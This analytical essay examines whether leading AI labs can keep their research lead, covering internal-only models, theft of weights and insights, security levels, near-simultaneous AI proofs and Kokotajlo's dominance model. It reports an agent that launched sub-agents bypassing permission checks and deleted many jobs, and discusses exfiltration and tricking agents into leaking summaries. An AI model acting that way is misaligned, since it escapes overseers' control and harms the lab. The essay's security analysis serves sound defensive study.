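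The interviewees were right that computing power would be scarce. In spring 2026 Anthropic made subscribers' session limits run out faster at busy times of day. But it kept serving them, which fits the financial argument for selling access. If a lab can sell $1 worth of computing for $2, it can buy twice as much computing next year as it gave up this year. Keeping the computing for its own research is better only if having it a year earlier is worth more than having twice as much, or if there are no more chips to buy. A lab that believes it is a few months away from fully automated research might reasonably decide that having the computing now is worth more.

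In September 2026 the FBI endorsed advice on how labs can stop Chinese companies from copying their models. One interviewee had thought the FBI might instead raid a lab that kept such a powerful system to itself. California's law fits the interviewees' milder prediction that labs would face transparency requirements.

Holding a model back seems to stop distillation. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, while seven labs were copying the models it sold. The delay also adds directly to a leader's advantage. If a lab uses each new model internally for six months before selling it, and rivals match it three months after that, they are nine months behind what the lab is using, even though public comparisons show a gap of three. Similarly, Raschka points out that labs may have reached the published scores earlier with private models.

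The delay would lose the lab six months of sales of its best model. The lab would also hear less from customers about problems, and outsiders would have less chance to spot dangers, which worried one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues. The delay protects an ability only while no other lab sells it. If a competitor releases an equally good model after two months, distillers can copy that one, and the first lab loses customers for the remaining four months in return for much less protection.

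## Theft of model weights and research files

A lab that keeps its best model internal stops customers from copying it, but the weights can still be stolen. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased model that was noticeably better at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Rivals could not rent or distil Model 2, so they would have had to steal its weights to get it.

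Anthropic expects the incentive to steal model weights to grow as customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get the same abilities in other ways, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report.

### What a stolen research agent is worth

Someone who steals the weights of an ordinary model can run it without paying its developer and can remove its safeguards. But open models tend to match closed ones within months, so the theft mainly gives a rival similar capabilities sooner.

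The weights of a capable research agent are worth more to a thief than those of a chatbot, because the thief can start thousands of copies, give them its own code and data, and have them design and test its next model. IFP, an American think tank, argued in a 2026 report that foreign adversaries would probably make stealing such weights a priority, because they could use them to automate the training of their own models. The stolen weights would also stay useful for longer, because the agent can help build its own replacement, whereas a stolen chatbot is out of date once a better one goes on sale.

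The number of agents a thief could run depends on its chips. If it had a tenth of Anthropic's computing power and gave agents the same share, it could run about 3,000 agents to Anthropic's 30,000, and it would have a tenth as much computing power left for experiments.

IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. The American advantage in production is larger, at 50 to 100 times, but Chinese developers also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A thief could also run stolen weights on rented chips, but would have to load them onto another company's servers, where someone might discover them. Stolen weights would be most useful to a thief that already had plenty of chips but lacked good agents. A criminal gang would probably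 do better to sell the weights or demand a ransom.

A thief can also use a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Someone who steals a key doesn't need chips, because the model runs on the lab's own, but the lab can cut off access as soon as it notices the theft, which it can't do with a stolen copy of the weights.

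### How much of its maker's research a model carries

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The model's design is the easiest part to recover. A thief has to know how many layers the model has and how they connect to run it, and can work out much of this from how the weights are arranged and the software that loads them.

The training method is much harder to recover from the weights, which contain no record of the order of the examples, the rewards for different answers or the experiments that failed. Without the paper that DeepSeek released alongside R1's weights, outsiders would have struggled to work out how the company had compared groups of answers during training.

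However, a thief can question a stolen model without restrictions. Anthropic summarises Claude's reasoning and blocks suspicious accounts to make distillation harder, but neither defence applies to a copy on someone else's servers. The thief can read every step of the reasoning, see the probability that the model gives each next word, and generate as many examples as the thief's chips allow. If the lab trained the model on its own design notes and logs, the thief could also ask repeatedly about secret methods, then test the answers to separate real methods from guesses.

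Even then, the model would not include anything its maker discovered after training it. Suppose a lab finds 200 insights a year and trains a new agent every six months. Just before each replacement, the lab's files would contain about 100 insights missing from the current agent's training data. A thief who stole both the weights and the files could run the agent and have it start from the lab's latest results.

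### Two terabytes against one kilobyte

Insights are far easier to smuggle out than weights because they take up far less space. Dean compared two terabytes of weights a month with one kilobyte of insights and called the difference a million-fold, but it is two billion-fold.

A thief would have to send about 770 kilobytes every second to steal two terabytes of model weights in 30 days, but only one byte every 43 minutes to steal a kilobyte of research insights in the same time. If the lab limited outgoing traffic to ten kilobytes a second, stealing the weights would take more than six years, but the insights would still get out in a tenth of a second.

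Dean regards restricting the fast connections out of data centres as the main challenge in protecting weights from criminal groups and insiders. Automation could make this easier, because research agents can do most of their work inside the data centre. A lab has to send a lot of text out of the servers that answer its customers, but it could limit outgoing data much more tightly on servers that run only internal models. That limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since two terabytes fits on a portable drive.

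Running more agents also requires more copies of the weights, because every group of chips that runs the model needs one. A model running in a dozen data centres is harder to guard than one on a few servers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects its exposure to grow as it starts using new computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

Efficiency gains could weaken the protection that large file sizes give model weights. In Dean's model, the weights of leading systems grow until early 2027 and then shrink, because automated research finds ways to get more ability from a smaller model. Halving the size of the weights would halve the time needed to steal them at any given transfer speed.

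An automated lab's complete research records, however, may take up as much space as its weights. Anthropic's agents produce an estimated 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If these averaged 20 kilobytes (an invented figure), a week's transcripts would total one to two terabytes. But a thief wouldn't need them all. They could search for the best results before taking anything out, or trick one of the lab's agents into summarising them.

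### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND first set out five classes of attacker in a 2024 study of model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse them for insights. Each class describes the people, time and money behind one operation:

| Class | Comparable effort | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
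| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

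The most capable states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a handful of class 5 operations. A lab that is one target among many might therefore face class 4 operations, while a lab with the world's best research agent should probably expect class 5.

Each class has a matching level of protection. A lab at level 3 can probably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee, and a lab at level 4 can probably stop most ordinary state operations. RAND is more cautious about level 5, describing it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

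Weights and insights have separate security scales. To protect an insight, a lab has to secure the underlying models to a suitable level and then add further measures. It might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thought thieves were more interested in the weights.

Level 4 protection for insights would require a lab to cut sensitive systems off from the internet, remove wireless internet from secure areas, shield rooms against escaping radio signals, and mask the windows with noise so that nobody outside could listen in. Opening the most sensitive material would require two people. The operating system would enforce the boundaries between compartments, so that even an administrator in one could not read files in another. Staff would have to report certain relationships, pass checks when leaving secure rooms, and take compulsory holidays, during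 which a colleague might notice anything irregular.

At level 5, researchers would work only in approved secure places and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments, and each compartment would buy its equipment through separate channels, in case a foreign state had tampered with one supplier. The lab would have to follow these rules even when an exception would get a broken system running again.

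Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that labs may be unable to take some of these steps without government help. Level 5 requires staff with security clearances or an equivalent, and facilities that can take years to build and accredit. Governments already do this vetting and accreditation, and they know more than a company can about foreign intelligence operations. In anonymous, informal polls at security workshops, Dean found a consensus that AI companies would probably need government assistance to reach level 5, and some agreement that it would take top-priority assistance and more than six months. These polls reflect what some specialists believed and don't measure how hard the job is.

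Money is another reason. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed that level 5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that didn't, so few would do it voluntarily. IFP cites much lower RAND estimates for a single highly secure data centre, of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at enterprise scale. These estimates cover less, since a data centre for running finished models is only one part of a lab. But they suggest that a lab could afford to protect one very valuable model long before it could protect everything.

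Governments can't guarantee safety either. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* cites a December 2026 New York Times report that hackers linked to China were suspected of breaching several American agencies' systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI.

### How well the leading labs protect themselves

The same Reuters article also covers a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter said that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

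The objection affects whether the labs fully meet level 3, but it hardly affects the conclusion about states. Anthropic had already said in its August risk report that its protections were meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer could currently stop these attackers.

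The August report lists ten controls on weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to the weights, and automatic alerts about unusual activity. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. The redactions may keep useful information from attackers, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

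Labs have probably improved since February 2024, when Ladish guessed that most were between security levels 2 and 3. They have also broadly kept to the AI 2027 timetable. Dean expected companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to be at level 2 for weights until 2026, largely because about 1,000 employees at each could work with the weights, and then to reach level 3.

In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). Model weights should have further protection, so breaking into a company's systems wouldn't necessarily let someone copy them. Research files may lack that protection, especially if ordinary staff use them every day.

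Outside suppliers are another weakness. According to Ladish, Chinese hackers stole many of the F-35 fighter's designs by breaking into less secure companies on the project and moving from there to others. AI labs also depend on cloud providers and contractors, and the contractors who got access to Mythos Preview in 2026 got it through a data-collection platform.

No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), but not of stealing weights. The campaigns are some evidence that these companies didn't have the weights, because a developer that could run Claude on its own chips would have little reason to query it through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

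A state could have stolen model weights and kept them to itself. Ladish argues that most state hacking never comes to light, since most of the targets in leaked records from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, don't appear in public disclosures. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen any weights. Research information has been exposed in at least one known breach, a 2023 intrusion that revealed internal details of OpenAI's work.

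### How automation changes the odds

Automation could make insights easier to defend by letting a lab treat them more like weights. RAND's second level of protection for weights requires a lab to store them only on servers, never on laptops, which rules out whole categories of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to isolate insights in the same way. But if agents made the discoveries inside a data centre, most of the details could stay there. The lab would have fewer laptops, phones and homes to protect, and fewer people to vet. AI can also help defend the lab by looking for flaws in its software and watching its networks for intruders.

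But a lab that keeps all its research in one place can lose all of it at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves take 10% of a lab's insights each year while the research is scattered across many devices. After automation, the lab moves everything into one guarded store, which has a 20% chance each year of being broken into and copied in full. The average annual loss doubles from 10% to 20%, although the lab loses nothing in four years out of five. The chance of at least one break-in within three years is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. The lab would have to halve the annual risk to bring the average loss back to 10%.

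How much a theft reduces the leader's advantage depends on whether the intruder keeps its access. A single theft gives the rival every insight the leader had that day, but the rival falls behind again as the leader's agents find more. If the access continues, the rival is never more than a few days behind in ideas, however fast the leader's agents work.

The agents can also create gaps in monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use. The agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions, so an intruder who had hijacked such an agent and quietly copied files might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very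 likely have prevented the incident.

AI also lets each of RAND's classes of attacker do more. RAND describes the classes by the people and money behind an attack, but Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Hacktron's team was less than a third the size of the group that RAND uses to describe class 3. If ten people with AI can do what used to take 100, a criminal group could mount an operation that RAND would have associated with a state, and a lab at level 3 would no longer be safe from criminals. States benefit too. The hackers suspected of breaching the CIA and FBI used an AI tool called Artex that can automate attacks on several organisations in quick succession.

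Leading labs have one advantage here because they get to use the best models first. In the cases Anthropic examined between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on the more capable Fable or Mythos. A lab can search its own systems for flaws using a model that attackers can't access yet. If someone stole that model, the lab would lose this advantage, and the thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for hacking.

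### Whether protection will come in time

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the leading American lab's best model while the lab's protection is still only at level 3. The American government finds out within a month, but Dean estimates that raising the protection of weights from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months, even as a top priority. The specialists polled at the workshops strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030.

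Twelve months may be optimistic, since Ladish cited a RAND estimate that the research needed for level 5 could take up to five years. Counted from the talk in February 2024, five years would end in February 2029, almost a year after OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. The labs may therefore have research agents worth stealing before they can stop a determined state from taking them.

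To shorten that period, IFP proposes that the American government build a small computing cluster at level 4 or 5 now, so that a company could move its most sensitive weights there if necessary. The cluster would protect only the agents that fit on its chips. A lab that wanted to run 30,000 agents at once would have to secure far more computing power or run most of them somewhere less safe.

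## Rivals that automate their research at the same time

Even a lab that leaks nothing can lose its advantage, because a rival may make the same discoveries independently. How long the lab's secrets last depends on how quickly rivals do research, and automation could speed up their work as much as the lab's own.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival doing research at today's pace has a 30% chance of finding a given secret within a year. If agents make its research ten times as fast, it does ten ordinary years of work in one, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. A secret is also likely to be found sooner if there are several rivals. With three of them at today's pace, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. If the rival that finds it then publishes it, as DeepSeek did with R1, everyone has it.

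### How close the leading labs are

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be automating their research at about the same time. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similarly steep rise over the same months. Before June, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every one the staff worked. The median researcher, who had used agents modestly at the start of the year, was using more than $600 worth of them a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 worth a day.

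People still direct much of the agents' work at both companies. Over six months at OpenAI, when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the cases.

It is harder to tell how far Google has automated its research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's figure that AI generates half of its new code, and a 2025 prediction by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". The researchers also warn that evidence on automation is limited everywhere. Most benchmarks test software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and choosing between them.

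These figures can't show who is ahead, because Anthropic counts tasks, OpenAI counts running time and Google counts code. Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that running time doesn't measure useful research. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that one lab is years ahead of the others. They would fit a gap of several months between OpenAI and Anthropic, or no gap at all.

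### What rivals can buy

A rival doesn't have to build its own research agents if the leader sells them. OpenAI's researchers work with Codex, a coding agent that the company also offers to customers. In November 2026, three computer scientists used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster method for a classic problem, connecting all the points in a network with the least total length. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson calls this a huge open problem that had stood for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he quotes their statement that AI had generated the main ideas entirely. The scientists then checked and simplified the argument.

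Even people at competing labs use these products. In September, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced several results about the equations of fluid motion. They had used a variety of models, including OpenAI's.

A rival could also afford a lot of automated research. Giving each of 1,000 researchers $600 worth of agents a day would cost $600,000 a day, or $150 million over 250 working days. That is far less than leading developers spend on chips, although a start-up or a university could not pay it.

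However, the leader's best tools are usually not for sale yet. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents had jumped in late July, rising from about $150 to about $600 within a month. He guessed that this was when staff got access to Astra. If so, they had it five or six weeks before the first customers. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had also spent six days training an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than Astra.

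A lab that buys a rival's tools can also leak ideas to that rival. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from Alpöge and Buckmaster's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. A serious competitor would presumably use a business account, but it would still be sending its research questions to its rival.

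### Near-simultaneous discoveries in 2026

Labs keep their training methods secret, so outsiders can't easily see how often two labs discover the same method. Shared discoveries are easier to see in mathematics, because the companies publish their proofs. In the second half of 2026, AI systems at different places reached the same or closely related results within hours or days of each other at least four times. Some of these discoveries were much more independent than others.

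The best-documented case began on September 1, when OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company then set groups of agents to work on every Millennium problem that was still open, and on some easier problems. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, and gave them the Euler result to build on. About 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 proved that a fluid starting from rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

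The rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, and it was wrong. They had solved a version of the Euler problem, which is not a Millennium problem. Their version allowed an outside force, while OpenAI's did not. OpenAI says that its staff and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs. But according to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on earlier published work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

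Even if OpenAI's proof owed nothing to the pair's methods, a garbled rumour about their work prompted its search. Altman said the company had been curious whether its models could do what Anthropic's had reportedly done. The search took less than four days. Hearing that someone has solved a famous problem doesn't help human mathematicians much, because they may still need years to find a solution themselves, but a lab with thousands of agents can act on the rumour the same afternoon. Automation may therefore make vague leaks more valuable, including those that reveal no method.

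On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain logic problems. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026), an article on the Russian science site N + 1, describes the two results as independent, but the matching dates are weak evidence of that. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both companies gave statements to the journal *Science*. Each may therefore have known about the other's announcement and timed its own to match, and the discoveries could have been weeks apart.

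The next pair of proofs came on November 23, when Anthropic published a proof of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP and OpenAI followed three hours and 47 minutes later, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The determinant of a square table of numbers is a sum of products of its entries, with some products added and others subtracted. The permanent is the same sum with every product added. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

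OpenAI almost certainly did not copy the proof that Anthropic had just published. OpenAI's proof came with about 440,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, while Anthropic's came with 73,000. In September, OpenAI had needed 17 hours to turn its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean code, so it is very unlikely to have read Anthropic's paper, found a different argument and written that in Lean in under four hours. OpenAI also proved a weaker result. For a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, Anthropic proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c*. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of *n*.

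It is less clear whether the two searches were independent. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, which covered the proofs on December 3, reports the order of publication but not whether either company knew what the other was doing. OpenAI may have had a finished proof and hurried to release it once Anthropic published. It may also have started because of a rumour, as it did in September. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are therefore good evidence that two labs had systems capable of the same very hard discovery in the same month, but they can't show that both labs would have attempted it without news of each other.

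### Whether similar models have similar ideas

If two labs' agents tend to have the same ideas, what one lab discovers and keeps secret will soon occur to the other lab's agents. The clearest test so far involved a single model. In July 2026, Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, heard the same open question about quantum cryptography at a talk in Berkeley. Each took it to OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan directed the model in two-hour stretches and corrected it between them. Sahai and a colleague, Prabhanjan Ananth, ran it inside a UCLA system that helps models propose and criticise solutions. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that both teams got a proof and submitted their papers three hours apart.

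Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. The difference for both teams was the new model, whose release gave everyone interested in the question the same chance at the same time. Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". A lab that sells a powerful research agent would probably have a similar effect on AI research, because its customers, including its competitors, would all use the agent on the field's obvious problems in the same few weeks.

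Copies of one model also tend to repeat each other, as the nine Claude agents did in Wen and colleagues' experiment until the researchers gave them different starting directions. Models from different labs should overlap less, but they have learned from much of the same public text, and the two VP ≠ VNP proofs suggest that they can still arrive at similar ideas. Aaronson thought the proofs' techniques looked alike, though he stressed that he understood only a little so far. Both proofs use a kind of compression followed by diagonalization, a standard way to build an object that differs from everything on a list. 新智元 reported that the companies took different routes. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (China's Science and Technology Daily), 张 (2026) reported that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. These accounts are compatible if the proofs share an outline and differ in detail.

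A leader could try to make its discoveries less predictable by having its agents pursue unusual research directions. That would protect some of them, but the agents would spend less time on the obvious directions, which are often the most promising.

Labs would probably rediscover each other's AI research less easily than each other's proofs. Everyone knows which theorems are worth proving, while a rival may not know that a secret training method exists. An agent can also check a proof with a computer in hours, but it may have to test a training method on thousands of chips. Rediscovery may also look more common in mathematics than it is, because a few weeks of headlines about paired proofs can draw attention away from results that only one lab found, such as the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Aaronson credits to Anthropic.

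But this comparison leaves out that a rival in AI research doesn't need the same insight as the leader, only one that has the same effect. OpenAI's weaker bound on the permanent still proved Valiant's conjecture. Similarly, a lab can halve its training costs with better data, a better network design or a better way of adjusting the weights, whichever of these the leader used.

### The case for a growing lead

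Rivals who automate might still fall further behind. Mink argues that a lab with early access to its own best models and a large budget for running them can improve its research and so build better models, which improve its research again. Its staff also learn how to assign tasks, keep useful notes and decide when to step in. Competitors who later buy the same model won't have that experience. Mink adds that OpenAI's figures don't show how large this advantage is or how fast it compounds.

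More computing power lets the leading lab run more agents and give them more experiments. For example, OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, across all the problems in its Navier–Stokes work. When the Euler result made one problem look promising, the company could move thousands of agents to it at once. A lab with a tenth of the chips might have had the same idea but needed weeks to follow it up.

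Even a modest difference in growth rates widens the leader's lead over time. If each lab's progress compounds and the leader's extra chips make its growth rate 20% higher, the follower needs 1.2 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one. The lead then grows by 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, for every year this continues.

Secret ideas may also be harder to rediscover when they build on one another. Suppose an insight makes sense only to someone who already has five earlier secret ones. If a rival has an independent 70% chance of having found each of the five, it has all of them only 17% of the time (0.7^5). A public theorem like VP ≠ VNP builds on literature that everyone can read, but after a year of private research, a leader's newest ideas might build on work that was never published.

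However, a leader can lose computing power and time to safety measures that a less careful follower skips. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its agents took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer while it improved its safeguards. When it tightened the rules again in August, the computing power used for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. But experiments on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so most of the chips were still used, on weaker systems.

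Followers might also pool what they know. In the 2019 AI Impacts post, Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be hard to form in AI because progress depended on a few gifted people talking face to face. Automation weakens that reason. If agents record their results and failures as text, two companies could combine a year of research by copying files. They would still have to trust each other, and antitrust law might stop them.

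### Kokotajlo's model and its mistake

These arguments reach different conclusions partly because they measure leads differently. Kokotajlo ran into this problem with the 2019 argument that one project could become dominant by hoarding its discoveries. He corrected the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), which also sets out a fuller version of the model.

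As in the 2019 version, each project shares or hoards its ideas. In this version, other projects can also rediscover a hoarded idea, and each project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use, so a project with more ideas finds new ones faster.

If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, each project's stock of ideas grows exponentially, following d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, where *I* is the number of ideas it has and *k* is a constant. Suppose a leader's and a follower's ideas both double every year, and the follower is one year behind. When the leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100. A year later they have 400 and 200. The gap has doubled from 100 ideas to 200, but the follower is still exactly one year behind.

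Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them keeps growing, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If both accelerate at three metres per second squared (an invented figure), the first car is about 32 metres ahead five seconds after it starts and 77 metres after ten.

The 2019 argument was right that the leader's hoard of ideas would outgrow everyone else's, but it relied on the assumption that a larger hoard would let the leader hold or lengthen its lead in years. When research speeds up tenfold, though, a three-year lead takes ten times as many hoarded ideas as before.

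In the hoarding case, the leader keeps its initial lead in time, but it does worse if most ideas are public. Kokotajlo imagines a leader that makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. In the car comparison, public research is a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of the leader's acceleration. The leader's lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

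If all research speeds up, a leader's advantage can grow in ideas but shrink in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that public research gives both labs nine ideas a year, the leader adds one of its own and the follower adds 0.9. If the leader is 30 ideas ahead, the follower, learning 9.9 a year, needs about three years to reach the leader's current position. If all research ran ten times as fast, the leader would be 31 ideas ahead after a year, but the follower would be learning 99 a year and could cover that distance in less than four months.

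Kokotajlo thought a 30-year lead would be enough for dominance at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, so three years would be enough at ten times that pace. In the windy case, however, a three-year lead shrinks to about 0.3 years as progress accelerates, so it is still worth only three years of progress at the old pace. He wrote that keeping the full three years would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He concluded that the core argument for dominance led to nearly the opposite conclusion, although he still thought dominance possible. He guessed that it would probably be enough for a single company to be doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when the acceleration began.

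Much therefore depends on how much of a leader's progress is private. If nearly all of it is, the lead in time holds steady while the lead needed for dominance shrinks, and the 2019 argument still holds. Automation could make more of a lab's progress private, because a company with thousands of agents gets a larger share of its ideas from its own research. Labs have also already become more secretive. But Kokotajlo's 30% was a guess, and he gave no calculation for it.

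One commenter asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". An army with weapons five years more advanced than its opponent's has much the same advantage whether the opponent would need five years or six months to catch up, as long as the war ends first. But for a company selling AI, six months may be too short to shut out a competitor.

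Kokotajlo still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than technology, which he thought made dominance more likely than in earlier periods of rapid progress. He was unsure whether this effect would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He also accepted that ideas may get harder to find as a field matures. In the car comparison, both cars would slow down, so the distance between them would shrink but they would stay three seconds apart.

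### Three illustrations

Three simplified cases show how leaks, automation and rediscovery interact. The unit for ideas is the ordinary year, which is the progress a lab makes in a year at today's pace.

In the first case, a follower does no research of its own and gets all of the leader's insights through leaks that arrive six months late. It trails by the leader's research speed multiplied by the delay, which is half a year of ordinary progress at normal speed and five years at ten times that speed. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the follower would need 1.7 times as much computing power as the leader to make up the first gap and about 180 times as much to make up the second. This assumes that leaks don't speed up along with research.

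In the second case, the follower automates exactly as the leader did, but six months later, and gets no leaks. It stays six months behind throughout. During the six months when only the leader has automated, the follower's deficit in ideas grows from half a year's worth of research at the ordinary pace to five years' worth. The deficit then stays the same unless research speeds up again, which would widen it. This assumes that the follower has the same chips, equally good agents and access to everything the leader built on.

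In the third case, the leader has a fixed set of secret discoveries worth one year of progress at the ordinary pace. A rival working at ten times that pace would rediscover them in a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, assuming it finds the same ideas or equally good ones. A leader working as fast as the rival would add another ordinary year's worth in those five weeks, so the case covers only a particular set of secrets, such as those a lab had before it automated.

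| | At normal speed | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Follower relying on leaks six months old | Half an ordinary year behind in ideas | Five ordinary years behind in ideas |
| Identical follower that automates six months later | Six months behind in time | Six months behind in time, five ordinary years in ideas |
| Fixed hoard worth one ordinary year | One year to rediscover | About five weeks to rediscover |

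When automation makes research ten times faster, the follower that relies on leaks and the follower that automates are both six months behind the leader, a gap equal to five years of research at normal speed. If the leader then stops all its leaks, the first follower has to do its own research at normal speed. After a year the leader has made ten years of normal progress and this follower has made one, so the gap has grown from five years to 14, and the follower would need 14 years to reach the position the leader has by then. The follower that automates never relied on leaks, so it is still six months behind.

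Perfect secrecy would therefore greatly slow a developer that can't automate its research, perhaps because it lacks chips, but would barely slow one that can. OpenAI and Anthropic both look much more like developers that can, though neither is clearly the leader and each has insights that the other lacks.

### When experiments set the pace

A tenfold speed-up may be too optimistic. OpenAI says computing power limits progress and expects it to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues also expect limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work to reduce any speed-up.

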